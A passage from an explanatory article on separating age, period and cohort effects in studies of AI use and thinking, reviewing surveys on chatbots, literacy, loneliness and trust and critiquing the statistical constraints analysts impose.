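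Data from AI companies have the same limitation. Anthropic (2026) compared users of its chatbot Claude who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a conversation that Claude judged successful. The gap was about 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about 4 after further adjustments for the model, type of use and country.

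Anthropic suggests that people may learn by doing, but it also notes that early adopters may differ from later ones and that people who got poor results may have left. All the conversations came from one week in February 2026, so a longer time since sign-up always meant an earlier sign-up date. Signing up to Claude is also not the same as adopting AI, since a new customer may already have used ChatGPT for three years.

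### Breaking up "period"

The period slope in the invented experiments could reflect the chatbot model people used, its price, school rules, the public mood about AI or the time of year. For example, coursework fell from 19% of Claude conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026, and Anthropic suggests this was partly because students in some countries were on holiday.

Several of these things can change at once even in randomised trials. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that AI made experienced programmers take 19% longer over tasks in early 2025. Among those who returned later that year, AI reduced the time by about 18%. By then the tools had changed, METR had cut participants' pay by two-thirds and more programmers were refusing to work without AI.

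Splitting the period effect into parts is useful because some of those parts differ between people surveyed at the same time. For example, one fifteen-year-old may pay for the newest model while a classmate uses an older one for free, or one school may ban chatbots while another encourages them. Researchers can compare these pupils despite the arithmetic link between age, survey year and birth year, because all three are the same for them.

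*Drift or Immaturity?* (2026), a statistics paper on judging cohorts from their early data, proves that researchers can isolate calendar influences that differ between groups. To do this, they must compare groups of the same age and cohort whose difference in exposure varies over time. An influence that all groups share cancels out of the comparison, so its linear trend remains mixed up with age and cohort effects. School rules differ between groups, but public mood is probably mostly shared.

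People who use different models may also have different tasks and budgets, and a fair comparison must account for this. In the February data, paying Claude users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model at the time, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones. Anthropic thinks speed, cost and usage limits may all influence the choice.

Randomly assigning the model would avoid this. In the 2036 experiment, researchers could give a third group of fifteen-year-olds an archived copy of the 2026 chatbot. If the whole period trend came from the chatbot, this group would lose 4 points under the first reading and 6 under the second. A loss of 5 would mean that the newer model was no better or worse for them than the old one, and that any period trend came from something else.

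### A template for the question

"Does AI harm young people's thinking?" is too vague to guide a study. A workable question states whose outcome it concerns, which use of AI it compares with what, over which span, and which decision depends on the answer. Researchers can fill in this template:

> Among [people of stated ages and birth years] in [place and years], how does [outcome, tested with or without AI at hand] differ after [length of time] of [a particular use of AI] compared with [a particular alternative]? The answer will help [decision-maker] decide [decision].

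For example, the people might be pupils born in 2011 at state schools in England, and the outcome might be an essay they write at eighteen without AI. The study could compare two ways of doing homework for three years: drafting with a chatbot, or drafting alone and using the chatbot only for comments. The answer would help schools decide whether to allow AI drafts.

A study needs to specify both the kind of AI use and the alternative it is compared with. Brookings distinguishes "narrow" AI use, which teachers build into well-designed lessons, from "wide" use of general chatbots without that structure. It expects narrow use to support learning and wide use to endanger it. A study that counted both as AI use could find an average effect of zero even though some pupils gained and others lost. The alternative might be no help, a search engine, or a human tutor, and whether AI looks good or bad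 could depend on which one is chosen.

The time span matters because an effect may take years to build up or may fade quickly. Orben and colleagues measured changes over one year and caution that other intervals would probably give different results.

The decision determines which slopes researchers need to know, if any.

| Decision | What it depends on | Could experiments supply it? |
|---|---|---|
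| Whether to allow chatbots for homework this year | The effect at the pupils' age this year | Yes |
| How much extra teaching a fifteen-year-old user will need in 2046 | π + γ | Yes, if current trends continue |
| Whether children should start using AI later | δ − τ + φ | Yes, if researchers assign starting dates at random |
| Whether schools should keep an older chatbot | The part of π that comes from the chatbot | Yes, if some pupils use the old one and others the new one at the same date |
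| Whether people born after 2010 will need extra help throughout life | γ | Not without a further assumption |

A rule that makes children wait a year to start using AI changes their adoption date, time since adoption and age at first use together. Legislators deciding on such a rule therefore need only the combined effect, which a well-designed study can estimate. But they would need to separate φ from τ to decide whether a child who starts at sixteen can safely use AI for as many years as one who started at twelve.

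## What common survey comparisons measure

Most evidence on AI and age comes from people who chose whether to use AI. Researchers usually compare young and old people at one date (which estimates α − γ), the same people at different dates (α + π), or people of the same age in different years (π + γ). Here α, π and γ are again the age, period and cohort slopes of the outcome itself, such as a test score, rather than of the effect of AI use. News reports, and sometimes the researchers, tend to mention only one of the two slopes in each estimate.

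### Young and old at one date

*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025), a widely cited study of AI use and critical thinking, compared people of different ages at one date, so the gaps between its age groups reflect α − γ. Gerlich recruited people in the United Kingdom through social media and analysed 666 questionnaires. Participants aged 17 to 25 reported the most use of AI tools and had the lowest critical thinking scores, while those aged 46 and over reported less use and had higher scores. Across the whole sample, people who used AI more scored lower.

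The scores are self-ratings. The published questionnaire has eight items on critical thinking, which ask, for example, how often people evaluate their sources and how confident they are at telling fake news from real news, but it has no problems to solve. An older participant with a high score may reason better than a younger one, or may just be more confident. Four of the eight items are about information from AI tools, and these are presumably hard to answer for people who rarely use AI.

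Life stage could also explain much of the age gap. Nearly half the participants had a doctorate, and more educated participants scored higher on critical thinking. Hardly anyone aged 17 to 25 has had time to earn a doctorate. If education accounts for the gap, many of the younger participants will close it by finishing their studies.

The link between AI use and low scores may come from the difference between age groups. Gerlich's regression adjusts for education, but age is not among its listed predictors. If young people rate themselves lower for any reason and also use AI more, heavy users will score lower on average even if AI has no effect on anyone.

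The size of the link is also unclear, because the paper gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The new table covers "deep thinking activities", measured by a single question about things like reading, puzzles and debates. The new table's main figures for education match those the paper reports for critical thinking to two decimal places, so at least one set is probably wrong.

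Brookings argues that AI may stunt children's thinking and cites a large study whose description fits Gerlich's. But Gerlich's youngest participants were 17, and comparing them with people over 46 cannot show that anyone's development fell short. To show that, researchers would need to know how 17-year-olds thought before chatbots existed, or how similar children develop with and without chatbots.

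The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has far better data on age differences in attitudes. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 5,119 US adults. The last three columns below show how people expected AI to affect society over the next 20 years.

| Age | Ever use chatbots | Negative | Positive | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
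| 18–29 | 66% | 48% | 14% | 8% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 39% | 17% | 12% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 38% | 18% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 35% | 15% | 21% |

Most of the others expected equal amounts of good and harm. Adults under 30 were the most likely to use chatbots and the most likely to expect harm. The table is consistent with either an age effect or a cohort effect. The age explanation is that people at the start of their careers may have the most to fear from AI, so today's twenty-five-year-olds will worry less once they are established. The cohort explanation is that people who grew up with social media may have learned to distrust technology companies and will still distrust them at sixty.

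Part of the gap comes from older people's uncertainty. Those aged 65 and over were no more hopeful than the under-30s, but many more of them were unsure. Leaving out those who were unsure, about 52% of the under-30s and 44% of those 65 and over expected harm, so the gap shrinks from 13 points to 8. The jump in uncertainty at 65 could be related to retirement, or to having been born before about 1961. Researchers cannot tell which from a single survey, even when the jump is sudden, because everyone of a given age was born at about the same time.

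The absence of an age gap does not rule out age and cohort effects either. Between 61% and 65% of each age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. This could mean that neither age nor cohort matters, or that the two have equal slopes and cancel out. Suppose the share who hold this view rises by a quarter of a percentage point with each year of age and with each later year of birth. Sixty-year-olds would then be 10 points higher than twenty-year-olds because they are older, and 10 points lower because they were born earlier. The share would be the same at every age in any one year, but the national figure would rise by a quarter of a point every year even with no period trend.

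Age gaps in chatbot use can also change too fast to be lasting differences between generations. In 2024, 55% of adults under 30 and 41% of those aged 30 to 49 had used a chatbot. By 2026 the gap had narrowed from 14 points to 5, although Pew had changed the wording of the question. The 2024 gap was mostly due to younger adults starting sooner.

Neither study can therefore support the claim that Gen Z thinks less critically than earlier generations did at the same age, or that AI has weakened young people's judgement. The Pew survey also cannot show whether today's young sceptics will remain sceptical.

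Other research on AI and thinking has the same weakness. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) examined 22 recent empirical papers on AI. All were cross-sectional, and only two also had parts that lasted for weeks. The papers relied on self-reports more than research on older technologies did, and hardly any looked at children.

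### The same people over time

Following the same people as they age can give a very different picture from comparing people of different ages. *Age and cognitive skills* (Hanushek, Kinne and colleagues, 2025) starts from an international test of adults' literacy and numeracy. Among 147,667 people in 25 countries, average scores fell from the late twenties or early thirties. In Germany, the average literacy score fell steadily from age 20. Many people have concluded from such figures that these skills start to decline early in adult life.

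Germany was the only country to retest its participants. There, 3,263 people aged 16 to 65 took a second test in 2015, on average about three and a half years after the first. For each age, the researchers calculated how much people's scores had changed per year. They added up these changes from age 16 to build a curve for a whole working life.

The researchers first had to correct for luck. Someone who does unusually well on one test has probably had some good luck that will not recur on the next. Suppose a woman scores one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) above average. If scores on the two tests correlate at 0.8, her second score will tend to be 0.2 standard deviations lower even if her ability has not changed. They added this expected drop back, and made the opposite correction for people who started below average.

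On the resulting curve, literacy rises strongly through the twenties and thirties, peaks at 46 and then falls slightly. Numeracy peaks at 41 and falls more steeply, but not below its level in the early twenties. The fifty-year-olds who scored lower than thirty-year-olds had probably never scored as high as the younger group, and had mostly kept the skills they had at thirty.

The two comparisons can be combined. At 35, say, the difference between neighbouring ages is negative, so α − γ is below zero, while individuals are still improving, so α + π is above zero. Subtracting one from the other gives

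(α + π) − (α − γ) = π + γ

which must be positive. In other words, people of a given age do better than people of that age did in earlier years. Hanushek and colleagues attribute the difference to cohorts, which may have had different schooling. It could also be a period effect, if something was improving the skills of adults of all ages.

They call their result a "pure age component", which is correct only if there was no such period effect. A person's birth year is the same at both tests, so a fixed advantage or disadvantage of their cohort cancels out, but the effects of a change in calendar year do not. Average literacy rose by 0.049 standard deviations between the tests, or about 0.014 a year. If better jobs or more reading on phones had raised everyone's literacy that much, the average effect of growing older would have been zero, and the peak due to age alone would have come before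 46. The retest gives good evidence that gains shrink with age, but the exact age of the peak depends on the period slope.

Hanushek and colleagues also discuss the assumption that the younger group will change at 50 as the older group did. Their curve needs this assumption to describe a single life, because it joins the changes of people who were 25 to those of different people who were 50. The assumption could be wrong. Schools might have prepared one cohort better for lifelong learning, for example, which would affect how fast its skills changed as well as their level. They suggest checking this by observing different cohorts at the same age. AI makes the check more important, because nobody who was 50 in 2015 had used a chatbot throughout their twenties.

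About two in five of the original participants did not take the second test. Those who did had slightly higher initial scores, but the difference was similar at all ages, and the researchers weighted the results to represent the whole population. They also think practice effects are very unlikely, because several years separated the tests, most people got different questions and nobody learned their scores.

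The study's most relevant result for AI is that changes in workers' skills with age varied with how much they used them. The researchers counted how many activities, such as reading manuals or calculating budgets, 2,497 workers did at least once a month at work and at home. Workers with above-median use of a skill showed no average decline in it by 65, while those with below-median use began to lose it in their mid-thirties. Chatbots can now do much of this reading and calculation for people. But workers who read a lot may differ from others in many ways, and the researchers caution that the link may not be causal. The result is a reason to measure how AI changes people's reading, but it does not show that using AI reduces their literacy.

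### People of the same age in different years

Some studies test people of the same age many years apart, which gives π + γ. Gerstorf, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Today's Older Adults Are Cognitively Fitter*, used two studies of older people in Berlin, one begun in 1990 and the other in 2010. Participants in the first were born between 1889 and 1922, and those in the second between 1925 and 1948. They matched 1,004 test results from each study by age at testing.

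The test measures perceptual speed. Participants see a key that pairs each digit with a symbol, and have 90 seconds to fill in the right symbols under rows of digits. At about age 78, the later group completed on average 12.21 more symbols than the earlier group, a difference of 1.20 standard deviations. The researchers compare this difference to being about 25 years younger. An earlier analysis of the same two studies had found a difference of 0.85 standard deviations.

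Both studies also retested people, so Gerstorf and colleagues could compare how they declined. Between 72 and 84, people in the earlier group lost an average of 14.16 symbols, and people in the later group lost 15.77. Neither this difference nor any difference in when decline began was statistically significant. People who start higher but decline at the same rate will still reach a given level of impairment later in life.

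The paper treats the gain at age 78 as a difference between cohorts, but the later group also took the test about twenty years after the earlier one. A gain of 12.21 symbols over 20 years means π + γ is about 0.6 symbols a year. The earlier group's loss of 14.16 symbols over 12 years means α + π is about −1.2 symbols a year. The table shows what follows if either cohort or period accounts for the whole gain.

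| Source of the gain at 78 | α | π | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort, for example better schooling in childhood | −1.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Period, for example better medicine at every age | −1.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the gain is a period effect, aging lowers people's scores by about 50% more than their own test records show, because improving conditions hide part of the loss. People already in their seventies would then start to decline faster if those conditions stopped improving, which would not happen if the gain is a cohort effect. The parallel declines don't show which effect is responsible, since a steady improvement would slow the decline in both groups equally.

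These results are for one ability, and the participants were better educated and better off than most people in Berlin. The two studies also used slightly different tests. The earlier study mostly used letters instead of symbols, and the researchers converted its scores using results from people who had taken both versions.

Gerstorf and colleagues also cite research from 2018 showing that the long rise in test scores has reversed among young men. If eighteen-year-olds score lower in 2030 than in 2020, researchers will therefore have to check whether scores are falling faster than they were before chatbots.

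### Smartphones and lonely teenagers

The best-known current dispute about π + γ concerns adolescent loneliness. *Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness* (Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, 2021) used data from PISA, an international survey of students aged 15 and 16. In 2000, 2003, 2012, 2015 and 2018, the survey asked a total of more than a million students in 37 countries about loneliness at school. Between 2012 and 2018, loneliness rose in 36 of the 37 countries, and the number of students with high levels of it nearly doubled.

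One argument for blaming phones is that loneliness rose in 36 countries, which a change in one country's schools or economy could not explain. Twenge and colleagues also found that loneliness was high where and when smartphone access and internet use were high. Income inequality, national income and family size were not significantly related to loneliness, and higher unemployment went with less of it. Loneliness rose more among girls. Testimony to the US House Committee on Education and the Workforce used the PISA results to support banning phones throughout the school day.

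But many things can spread worldwide in six years, and anything that spread alongside smartphones would produce much the same pattern. PISA's timing is also imprecise, because no PISA survey between 2003 and 2012 included this question.

Even if phones are responsible, the PISA results are not enough to tell whether they had a period or a cohort effect. The fifteen-year-olds surveyed in 2018 were born six years after those surveyed in 2012, so the two groups differ in both period and cohort. Phones might have made people of all ages lonelier in the 2010s, or might have permanently changed children who had them from an early age. Because PISA covers a single age group, either effect could explain even a sharp bend in the series. If adults were surveyed in the same years, a sudden rise in loneliness at every age would point to a period effect, while a rise that reached twenty-year-olds five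 years after fifteen-year-olds would point to a cohort effect. A study that tested only fifteen-year-olds before and after ChatGPT's release would have the same problem.

The debate has since moved towards whether social media harms the young people who use it, which is a question about the effect of use. The 2026 *World Happiness Report*, an annual international study of wellbeing, included arguments from both sides. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is not reasonably safe for children and claim "overwhelming evidence of severe and widespread direct harms". Their seven lines of evidence include surveys of young people and of their parents and teachers, companies' internal documents, and studies that follow users over time. They also cite experiments in which people cut down their use, and natural experiments, where outside events changed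 access to social media. They argue that the harm is large enough to change population averages.

Experiments provide the best of this evidence that use affects individuals, but they are less informative about how much of the rise since 2012 is due to phones. A girl who gives up social media for a month while her friends stay on it may feel left out, but if everyone at her school gave it up, the school might become more sociable. An experiment on separate individuals could therefore miss much of the harm or benefit that comes from everyone using the same apps.

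In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent expert reports on social media and adolescent mental health. The reports cited similar kinds of research but shared fewer than 1% of their sources, and professional bodies have drawn different conclusions from similar evidence. This is a reason not to treat any one expert report as a summary of the whole field, though it does not show that social media is safe.

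Other findings in the World Happiness Report (2026) suggest that social media use explains at most part of the large falls in young people's wellbeing seen in some countries. Among girls in the UK and Ireland, going from a low to a high sense of belonging at school was associated with four times as large a gain in life satisfaction as going from high to low social media use. Across 47 countries, the gain was six times as large. These are associations, however, and the two explanations may overlap. If phones stop classmates talking to each other, they may reduce life satisfaction by reducing belonging.

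In a critical reading of the Wellbeing Research Centre's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), the Happier Lives Institute's piece of the same name (2026) notes that heavier social media use in the United States seems to explain only a small difference between that country and the UK. It adds that most of the report's evidence, except in Haidt and Rausch's chapter, is correlational or concerns internet use in general. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre's report, young people who use social media for less than an hour a day report higher wellbeing than those who never use it. By one estimate, adolescents average two and a half hours a day.

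The rise in loneliness at school between 2012 and 2018 is well documented, and phones plausibly contributed to it. But nobody has established how much of the rise they caused, and even a reliable figure would not show whether the teenagers of 2018 will still be lonelier in middle age than earlier cohorts at the same age.

### Finding the comparison behind a headline

Headlines often leave out a date that readers need to interpret the comparison. "Young people trust AI more than their parents do" compares two age groups now, which estimates the age effect minus the cohort effect (α − γ). "Young people trust AI more than their parents did at their age" compares people of the same age in two different years, which estimates the period effect plus the cohort effect (π + γ).

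Headlines about a national average, such as the share of Americans who trust other people in the US General Social Survey, compare whole populations in different years. In a straight-line model, the average equals a constant plus

(α − γ) × average age + (π + γ) × year

If the average age stays the same, the national average changes by π + γ each year. If the average age rises, part of the change comes from the gap between young and old. In the invented trust surveys, where α − γ is 0.2 and π + γ is −0.5, the national average would fall by 5 points over ten years if the average age stayed the same, and by 4.6 points if the average age rose by two years.

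The headlines in this table are examples of each type.

| Headline | Who is compared | What the comparison estimates | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gen Z fears AI more than pensioners do" | People of different ages at one date | α − γ | Whether the young will change their minds as they age |
| "Adults' reading improves until their mid-forties" | The same people at different dates | α + π | Whether they improved because of age or the times |
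| "Teenagers are lonelier than in 2012" | People of the same age at different dates | π + γ | Whether they will stay lonelier as adults |
| "Trust has fallen since the 1970s" | The whole population at different dates | π + γ, if the average age is unchanged | Whether everyone lost trust or less trusting cohorts replaced older ones |

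## Statistical models that return a single answer

Researchers usually want one slope each for age, period and cohort. Several statistical models provide these, each by adding a *constraint*, an assumption that selects one point on the solution line. Some researchers choose the constraint and defend it, while others may not know that their software's calculations impose one.

### Falling trust in the United States

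Since 1972, the US General Social Survey has asked Americans whether most people can be trusted or "you can't be too careful" in dealing with them. In *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, Fosse (2023) analysed the answers of 41,126 people up to 2018. The table gives the estimated share who thought most people could be trusted, for four of the fourteen age groups and four of the ten periods.

| Age | 1970–74 | 1985–89 | 2000–04 | 2015–19 |
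|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 | **38%** | 27% | 22% | 20% |
| 33–37 | 48% | **41%** | 30% | 27% |
| 48–52 | 50% | 47% | **41%** | 34% |
| 63–67 | 45% | 44% | 43% | **40%** |

The bold diagonal follows people born around 1952, whose trust hardly changed in 45 years. Over the same years, trust among 18-to-22-year-olds fell by nearly half.

Fosse's model uses log-odds, which, unlike percentages, have no upper or lower limit. On this scale, α + π is −0.192 and π + γ is −0.677 over the same length of time. On average, then, trust falls slightly as people born in the same year grow older, and much faster from one cohort to the next at a given age. These two sums determine the solution line. The table below shows the point on that line that each of five constraints gives.

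| Constraint | Age slope α | Period slope π | Cohort slope γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No period trend | −0.19 | 0 | −0.68 |
| No cohort trend | +0.49 | −0.68 | 0 |
| No age trend | 0 | −0.19 | −0.49 |
| Smallest effects, counting every group | +0.36 | −0.55 | −0.13 |
| Smallest slopes | +0.10 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

In the first row, trust declines because less trusting generations replace more trusting ones. In the second, generations do not differ, and something has been lowering trust at every age for half a century. All five rows fit the survey equally well.

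### Leaving out a variable

According to Fosse and Winship, the most common approach by far is to leave one or more of the three variables out of the model, often without mentioning the identification problem. One of their examples is Robert Putnam's 1995 work on trust. With the trust data, leaving out period gives a result close to the first row, and leaving out cohort gives one close to the second.

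Leaving out a variable sets both its slope and its curvature to zero. Analysts can test only the curvature assumption against the data. Fosse did this for trust and found that removing the curvature of any one of age, period or cohort made the fit significantly worse. By this test, an analyst should not leave out any of the three. But under a criterion that penalises complicated models more heavily, the best model included both sums of slopes and only the age curvature.

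Researchers can assume a flat trend and still keep the bends around it. Bell defends this approach, as long as they state the assumption openly and have a reason for it. When he assumed a flat period trend in an earlier study of mental health in Britain, the estimated path over life changed from a U shape, with a low point in middle age, to a more continuous decline. Bell thinks the decline is more plausible but concedes that the assumption is a big one.

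In research on AI, a flat period trend would be hard to defend for any outcome that chatbots affect, because the tools and their use have changed so much from year to year. Assuming a flat cohort trend rules out steady, lasting harm to those who grow up with AI, which is the possibility many people worry about most. Assuming a flat age trend may be reasonable over a short span of adult life, such as ages 35 to 45 for a vocabulary test, if earlier research supports it.

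### Setting two groups equal

In 1973, Mason and colleagues proposed a constraint that looks much weaker. The analyst assumes that two groups, usually adjacent ones, have the same effect, for example that the period effect is the same in 2026 as in 2027. All the other age, period and cohort effects are free to vary, and the software returns a full set of estimates.

Assuming that two years have the same period effect fixes the age, period and cohort slopes. The data already determine how much the yearly change in the period effect differs from one year to the next, so fixing the change between two years fixes it for all the others. Suppose that the true period effect lowers trust by a tenth of a point every year. An analyst who assumes the same effect for 2026 and 2027 makes an error of a tenth of a point, too small for any normal survey to detect. But this makes all three estimated slopes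 wrong by a tenth of a point per year, so the estimated effect of ageing from twenty to eighty is wrong by 6 points. The sociologist Willard Rodgers, whom Fosse and Winship quote, called such a constraint "exquisitely precise" and warned that small measurement errors could have equally large consequences.

Regrouping ages or years can introduce the same kind of constraint without the analyst noticing. Bell gives the example of labelling everyone aged 18 or 19 as 19. Age then no longer exactly equals survey year minus birth year, so the software stops reporting an error. Grouping birth years into five-year bands while keeping single years of age and survey, as researchers often do, has the same effect. The estimates then depend on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups.

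Masters and Powers (2020), in *Clarifying assumptions in age-period-cohort analyses and validating results*, showed how much the choice of constraint can matter. They re-examined a study by Kramer and colleagues of US heart disease deaths from 1973 to 2010, which had assumed that the first two five-year periods had equal effects. When they applied this constraint to white men's death rates, they found no change by period and a very steep fall by cohort. The death rate had dropped at every age between those first two periods, for example from 420 to 358 per 100,000 among men aged 50 to 54, and under the constraint the model had to attribute the whole drop to cohorts. Setting the last two periods equal instead gave substantially different results.

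Masters and Powers then imagined four research teams studying the ratio of black to white death rates, each using a different but defensible equality constraint. The four sets of estimates for men differed widely from one another.

Supporters of the method have always said that theory should justify the constraint. Mason and Smith followed this rule in their work on tuberculosis when they set the effects of ages 5–9 and 10–14 equal. Bell treats this as a respectable exception, as do Fosse and Winship. Fosse and Winship also note that an analyst who sets several groups equal can test whether the constraints are consistent with each other.

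A study of AI and writing might assume equal period effects in two survey years before ChatGPT's release, say 2018 and 2019, because no chatbot was yet in wide use. But phones, schools and reading habits were also changing in those years. If those changes lowered scores even slightly, the error would carry over to every later year, including the years the study was about.

### The intrinsic estimator

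Wenjiang Fu, Yang Yang, Kenneth Land and colleagues developed the intrinsic estimator as a general-purpose method that chooses a solution for the researcher. Of all the solutions that fit the data equally well, it selects the one with the smallest sum of squared age, period and cohort effects. This is the solution nearest the origin, where every effect is zero.

The estimator's results vary less from sample to sample than those of other methods using the same coding, and it is "unbiased". But as Fosse and Winship explain, unbiased here means only that estimates from many samples would average out to what the estimator would give for the whole population, which need not be the true age, period or cohort effect.

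A more practical problem is that distance from the origin depends on how the analyst codes the groups. The effects within each variable add up to zero, so the software estimates all but one of them and obtains the last by subtraction. The distance calculation leaves out that last effect, so the result can change with the analyst's choice of which group to omit.

In the invented trust surveys from earlier, trust fell by 3 points a decade within a cohort and by 5 at a fixed age. This example adds a bend to the age pattern, so that people aged 30 and 40 score 5 points more than before and those aged 20 and 50 score 5 points less. The table compares two solutions that both fit the new averages perfectly.

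| Slopes per decade (age, period, cohort) | Sum of squares, omitting the first group of each variable | Sum of squares, omitting the last group of each variable |
|---|---|---|
| +1.8, −4.8, −0.2 | **80.4** | 134.4 |
| +0.8, −3.8, −1.2 | 95.4 | **119.4** |

Each bold figure is the smallest that any solution can achieve under that coding. If the analyst omits the youngest age group, the first survey and the earliest cohort, the estimator returns the top row, where cohort accounts for a 1-point difference between people born fifty years apart. If the analyst omits the last group of each instead, the estimator returns the bottom row, where the difference is 6 points, even though the survey data are the same.

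The number of groups also matters. Matsumoto shows that, when every group is included in the sum, the squares produced by a slope of 1 add up to n(n + 1)(n − 1)/12, where n is the number of groups. Fosse's trust data have 10 periods and 23 cohorts, which gives 82.5 for period and 1,012 for cohort. The same slope therefore adds about twelve times as much to the total for cohort as for period, so the solution with the smallest total tends to have a nearly flat cohort trend. The fourth row of the trust constraints comes from this calculation.

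An AI study could have a much worse imbalance. Six annual surveys of people aged 10 to 80 would cover 76 birth years, and a cohort slope would then add about two thousand times as much as an equal period slope. An analyst might conclude that AI had affected all generations alike, when that result came from the table having far more birth years than survey years.

Fosse and Winship propose an alternative for researchers who still want to use this approach. Their *orthogonal estimator* minimises only the sum of the squared age, period and cohort slopes, so the number of groups and the choice of omitted group no longer affect the result. It gives the last row of the trust constraints, where the cohort slope is three times as large as in the row above. But they see no reason to expect this version to find the true effects either, and recommend it only as a starting point. There is no general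 reason why the causes of trust, or of writing ability, should have the smallest possible effects.

Masters and Powers make the best case for the intrinsic estimator. They argue that a mechanical rule prevents researchers from picking the constraint that suits their favourite hypothesis. In the heart disease data, omitting the first or last groups made little difference to the intrinsic estimator's results. Those results were also similar to the results of three other methods, including the hierarchical model and Bayesian smoothing described below. They recommend preferring results that are consistent within a method and across methods.

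The first argument is sound within limits, because a fixed rule does reduce cherry-picking. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence, because several of these methods favour small effects and so can agree by sharing an error. Masters and Powers warn that their results for women could be falsely reassuring. Three of the four equality constraints gave consistent patterns, but the fourth gave a strikingly different one. They also accept that every such model gives biased estimates unless its constraint is true of the population.

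### The hierarchical model

Yang and Land's hierarchical model starts from the reasonable observation that survey respondents belong to groups. Everyone interviewed in 1994 shares a survey year, and everyone born in 1952 shares a birth year. Multilevel models routinely handle such groupings, for example pupils within schools. The model represents the effect of age with a curve made from age and age squared, and it treats the period and cohort effects as *random effects*, meaning draws from two bell curves centred on zero.

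Treating an age, period or cohort effect as random penalises large values of that effect, and this penalty determines which solution the model returns. The software then produces estimates without a warning, and some users have wrongly concluded that the model overcomes the identification problem.

Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, proved that when only one of the three effects is random, its estimated slope is zero, whatever the data. Suppose the random effect is cohort. The software can remove any cohort slope and adjust the age and period slopes to compensate without changing any prediction. The model penalizes the cohort slope but not the other two, so the solution without a cohort slope fits equally well and has a smaller penalty. Luo and Hodges confirmed this by computer for 5,488 combinations of table size and penalty strength.

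When both period and cohort are random effects, as in Yang and Land's model, moving a slope from cohort to period reduces the penalty on cohort and increases the penalty on period. The model tends to assign the slope to period and age. Bell and Jones, whose work Fosse and Winship summarise, traced this to the fact that there are more cohorts than periods, so the same slope creates more total variation among cohorts.

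Luo and Hodges found that curvature also affects the answer. They simulated surveys with six age groups, five periods and ten cohorts, in which only cohort had any effect. They kept the cohort slope constant, varied the size of a bend in the cohort effect, and created 100 datasets for each size. The software assigned the cohort slope to age and period in all 100 datasets with no bend, and correctly assigned it to cohort in all 100 with a large bend.

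In between, the number of datasets in which the software correctly removed the period slope rose to 80, fell to 2 and then rose to 100 as the bend grew. At these middle sizes, two quite different solutions each scored better than any solution close to them, and the software stopped at whichever it reached. A researcher could therefore get a different cohort trend from the same data by changing the software's starting values.

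Fosse and Winship fitted the hierarchical model to General Social Survey data on trust from 1972 to 2016 and got a cohort trend with no overall slope. Assuming a slope of zero gave nearly the same result. They note that published hierarchical studies of trust, confidence in institutions, happiness and obesity all contain this assumption. A reader of one of the trust studies might conclude that generational replacement had nothing to do with the decline in trust, although the model had practically assumed this in advance.

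The choice of which variables to make random can also change a study's conclusion. Luo and Hodges analysed happiness among 54,674 participants in the same survey between 1974 and 2014. Their three models with random cohort effects showed little difference between cohorts, but found that Americans had become less happy in the most recent decade. The three with ordinary cohort effects showed that later cohorts were less happy and that happiness had not changed by period.

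Defenders reply that people belong to periods and cohorts, and that a model should reflect this. Luo and Hodges accept that the grouping is reasonable, but argue that if grouping were the only issue, the results should not depend so heavily on which effects are random. Masters and Powers found that the model gave results similar to those of other models on heart disease, but this does not settle the dispute, for the reasons above.

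Researchers studying AI use can still use a random effects model if they ignore its slopes. Jones and colleagues used one this way in their mortality study. Researchers could use a similar analysis to look for a sudden difference in writing between pupils who learned to write just before chatbots arrived and those who learned just after. But the analysis could not establish whether writing had been getting steadily worse from one cohort to the next.

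### Bayesian smoothing

Bayesian methods combine the data with a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the data about which values are more plausible. In Bayesian smoothing, the prior favours similar effects for neighbouring groups. A common version, the random walk, treats each group's effect as the previous group's effect plus a random step. The prior treats large steps as unlikely, so estimates for people born in 1990 and 1991 stay close unless the data support a larger difference.

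Matsumoto tested whether smoothing recovers the right slopes better than other methods. He created artificial data with ten age groups, ten periods and 1,000 observations, and gave each effect a slope of 0.1, −0.1 or zero. This made 13 combinations, leaving out the case with no slopes and counting combinations that differ only by reversing every sign as one. He then fitted a random walk model, a random effects model and ridge regression, which produces results similar to the intrinsic estimator's. Unlike Yang and Land's, his random effects model also treated age as random.

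The random walk model recovered the slopes well in 10 of the 13 cases, but the other two models did so in only 4. The table shows each model's approximate cohort slope for five of the cases.

| True slopes (age, period, cohort) | Random effects | Ridge regression | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
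| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The random effects model never recovered the cohort slope. In the first case, it split a pure cohort trend into false age and period trends. In the last case, the three slopes cancel out, much as in Gelman's example of party loyalty, so the data contain no straight-line trend and any method that favours small effects will find none.

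The random walk model's success depended on a zigzag that Matsumoto built into the artificial data. Only effects with a slope had it, and they rose by 0.2, stayed level, then rose by 0.2 again. The zigzag can be estimated from the data, so it revealed which variables had slopes. Real effects need not follow this pattern. A cohort effect could be a perfectly smooth decline, while a period effect could jump around without any trend. Matsumoto acknowledges that he did not try other patterns of curvature, and that there are few clues to the slopes when curvature is small.

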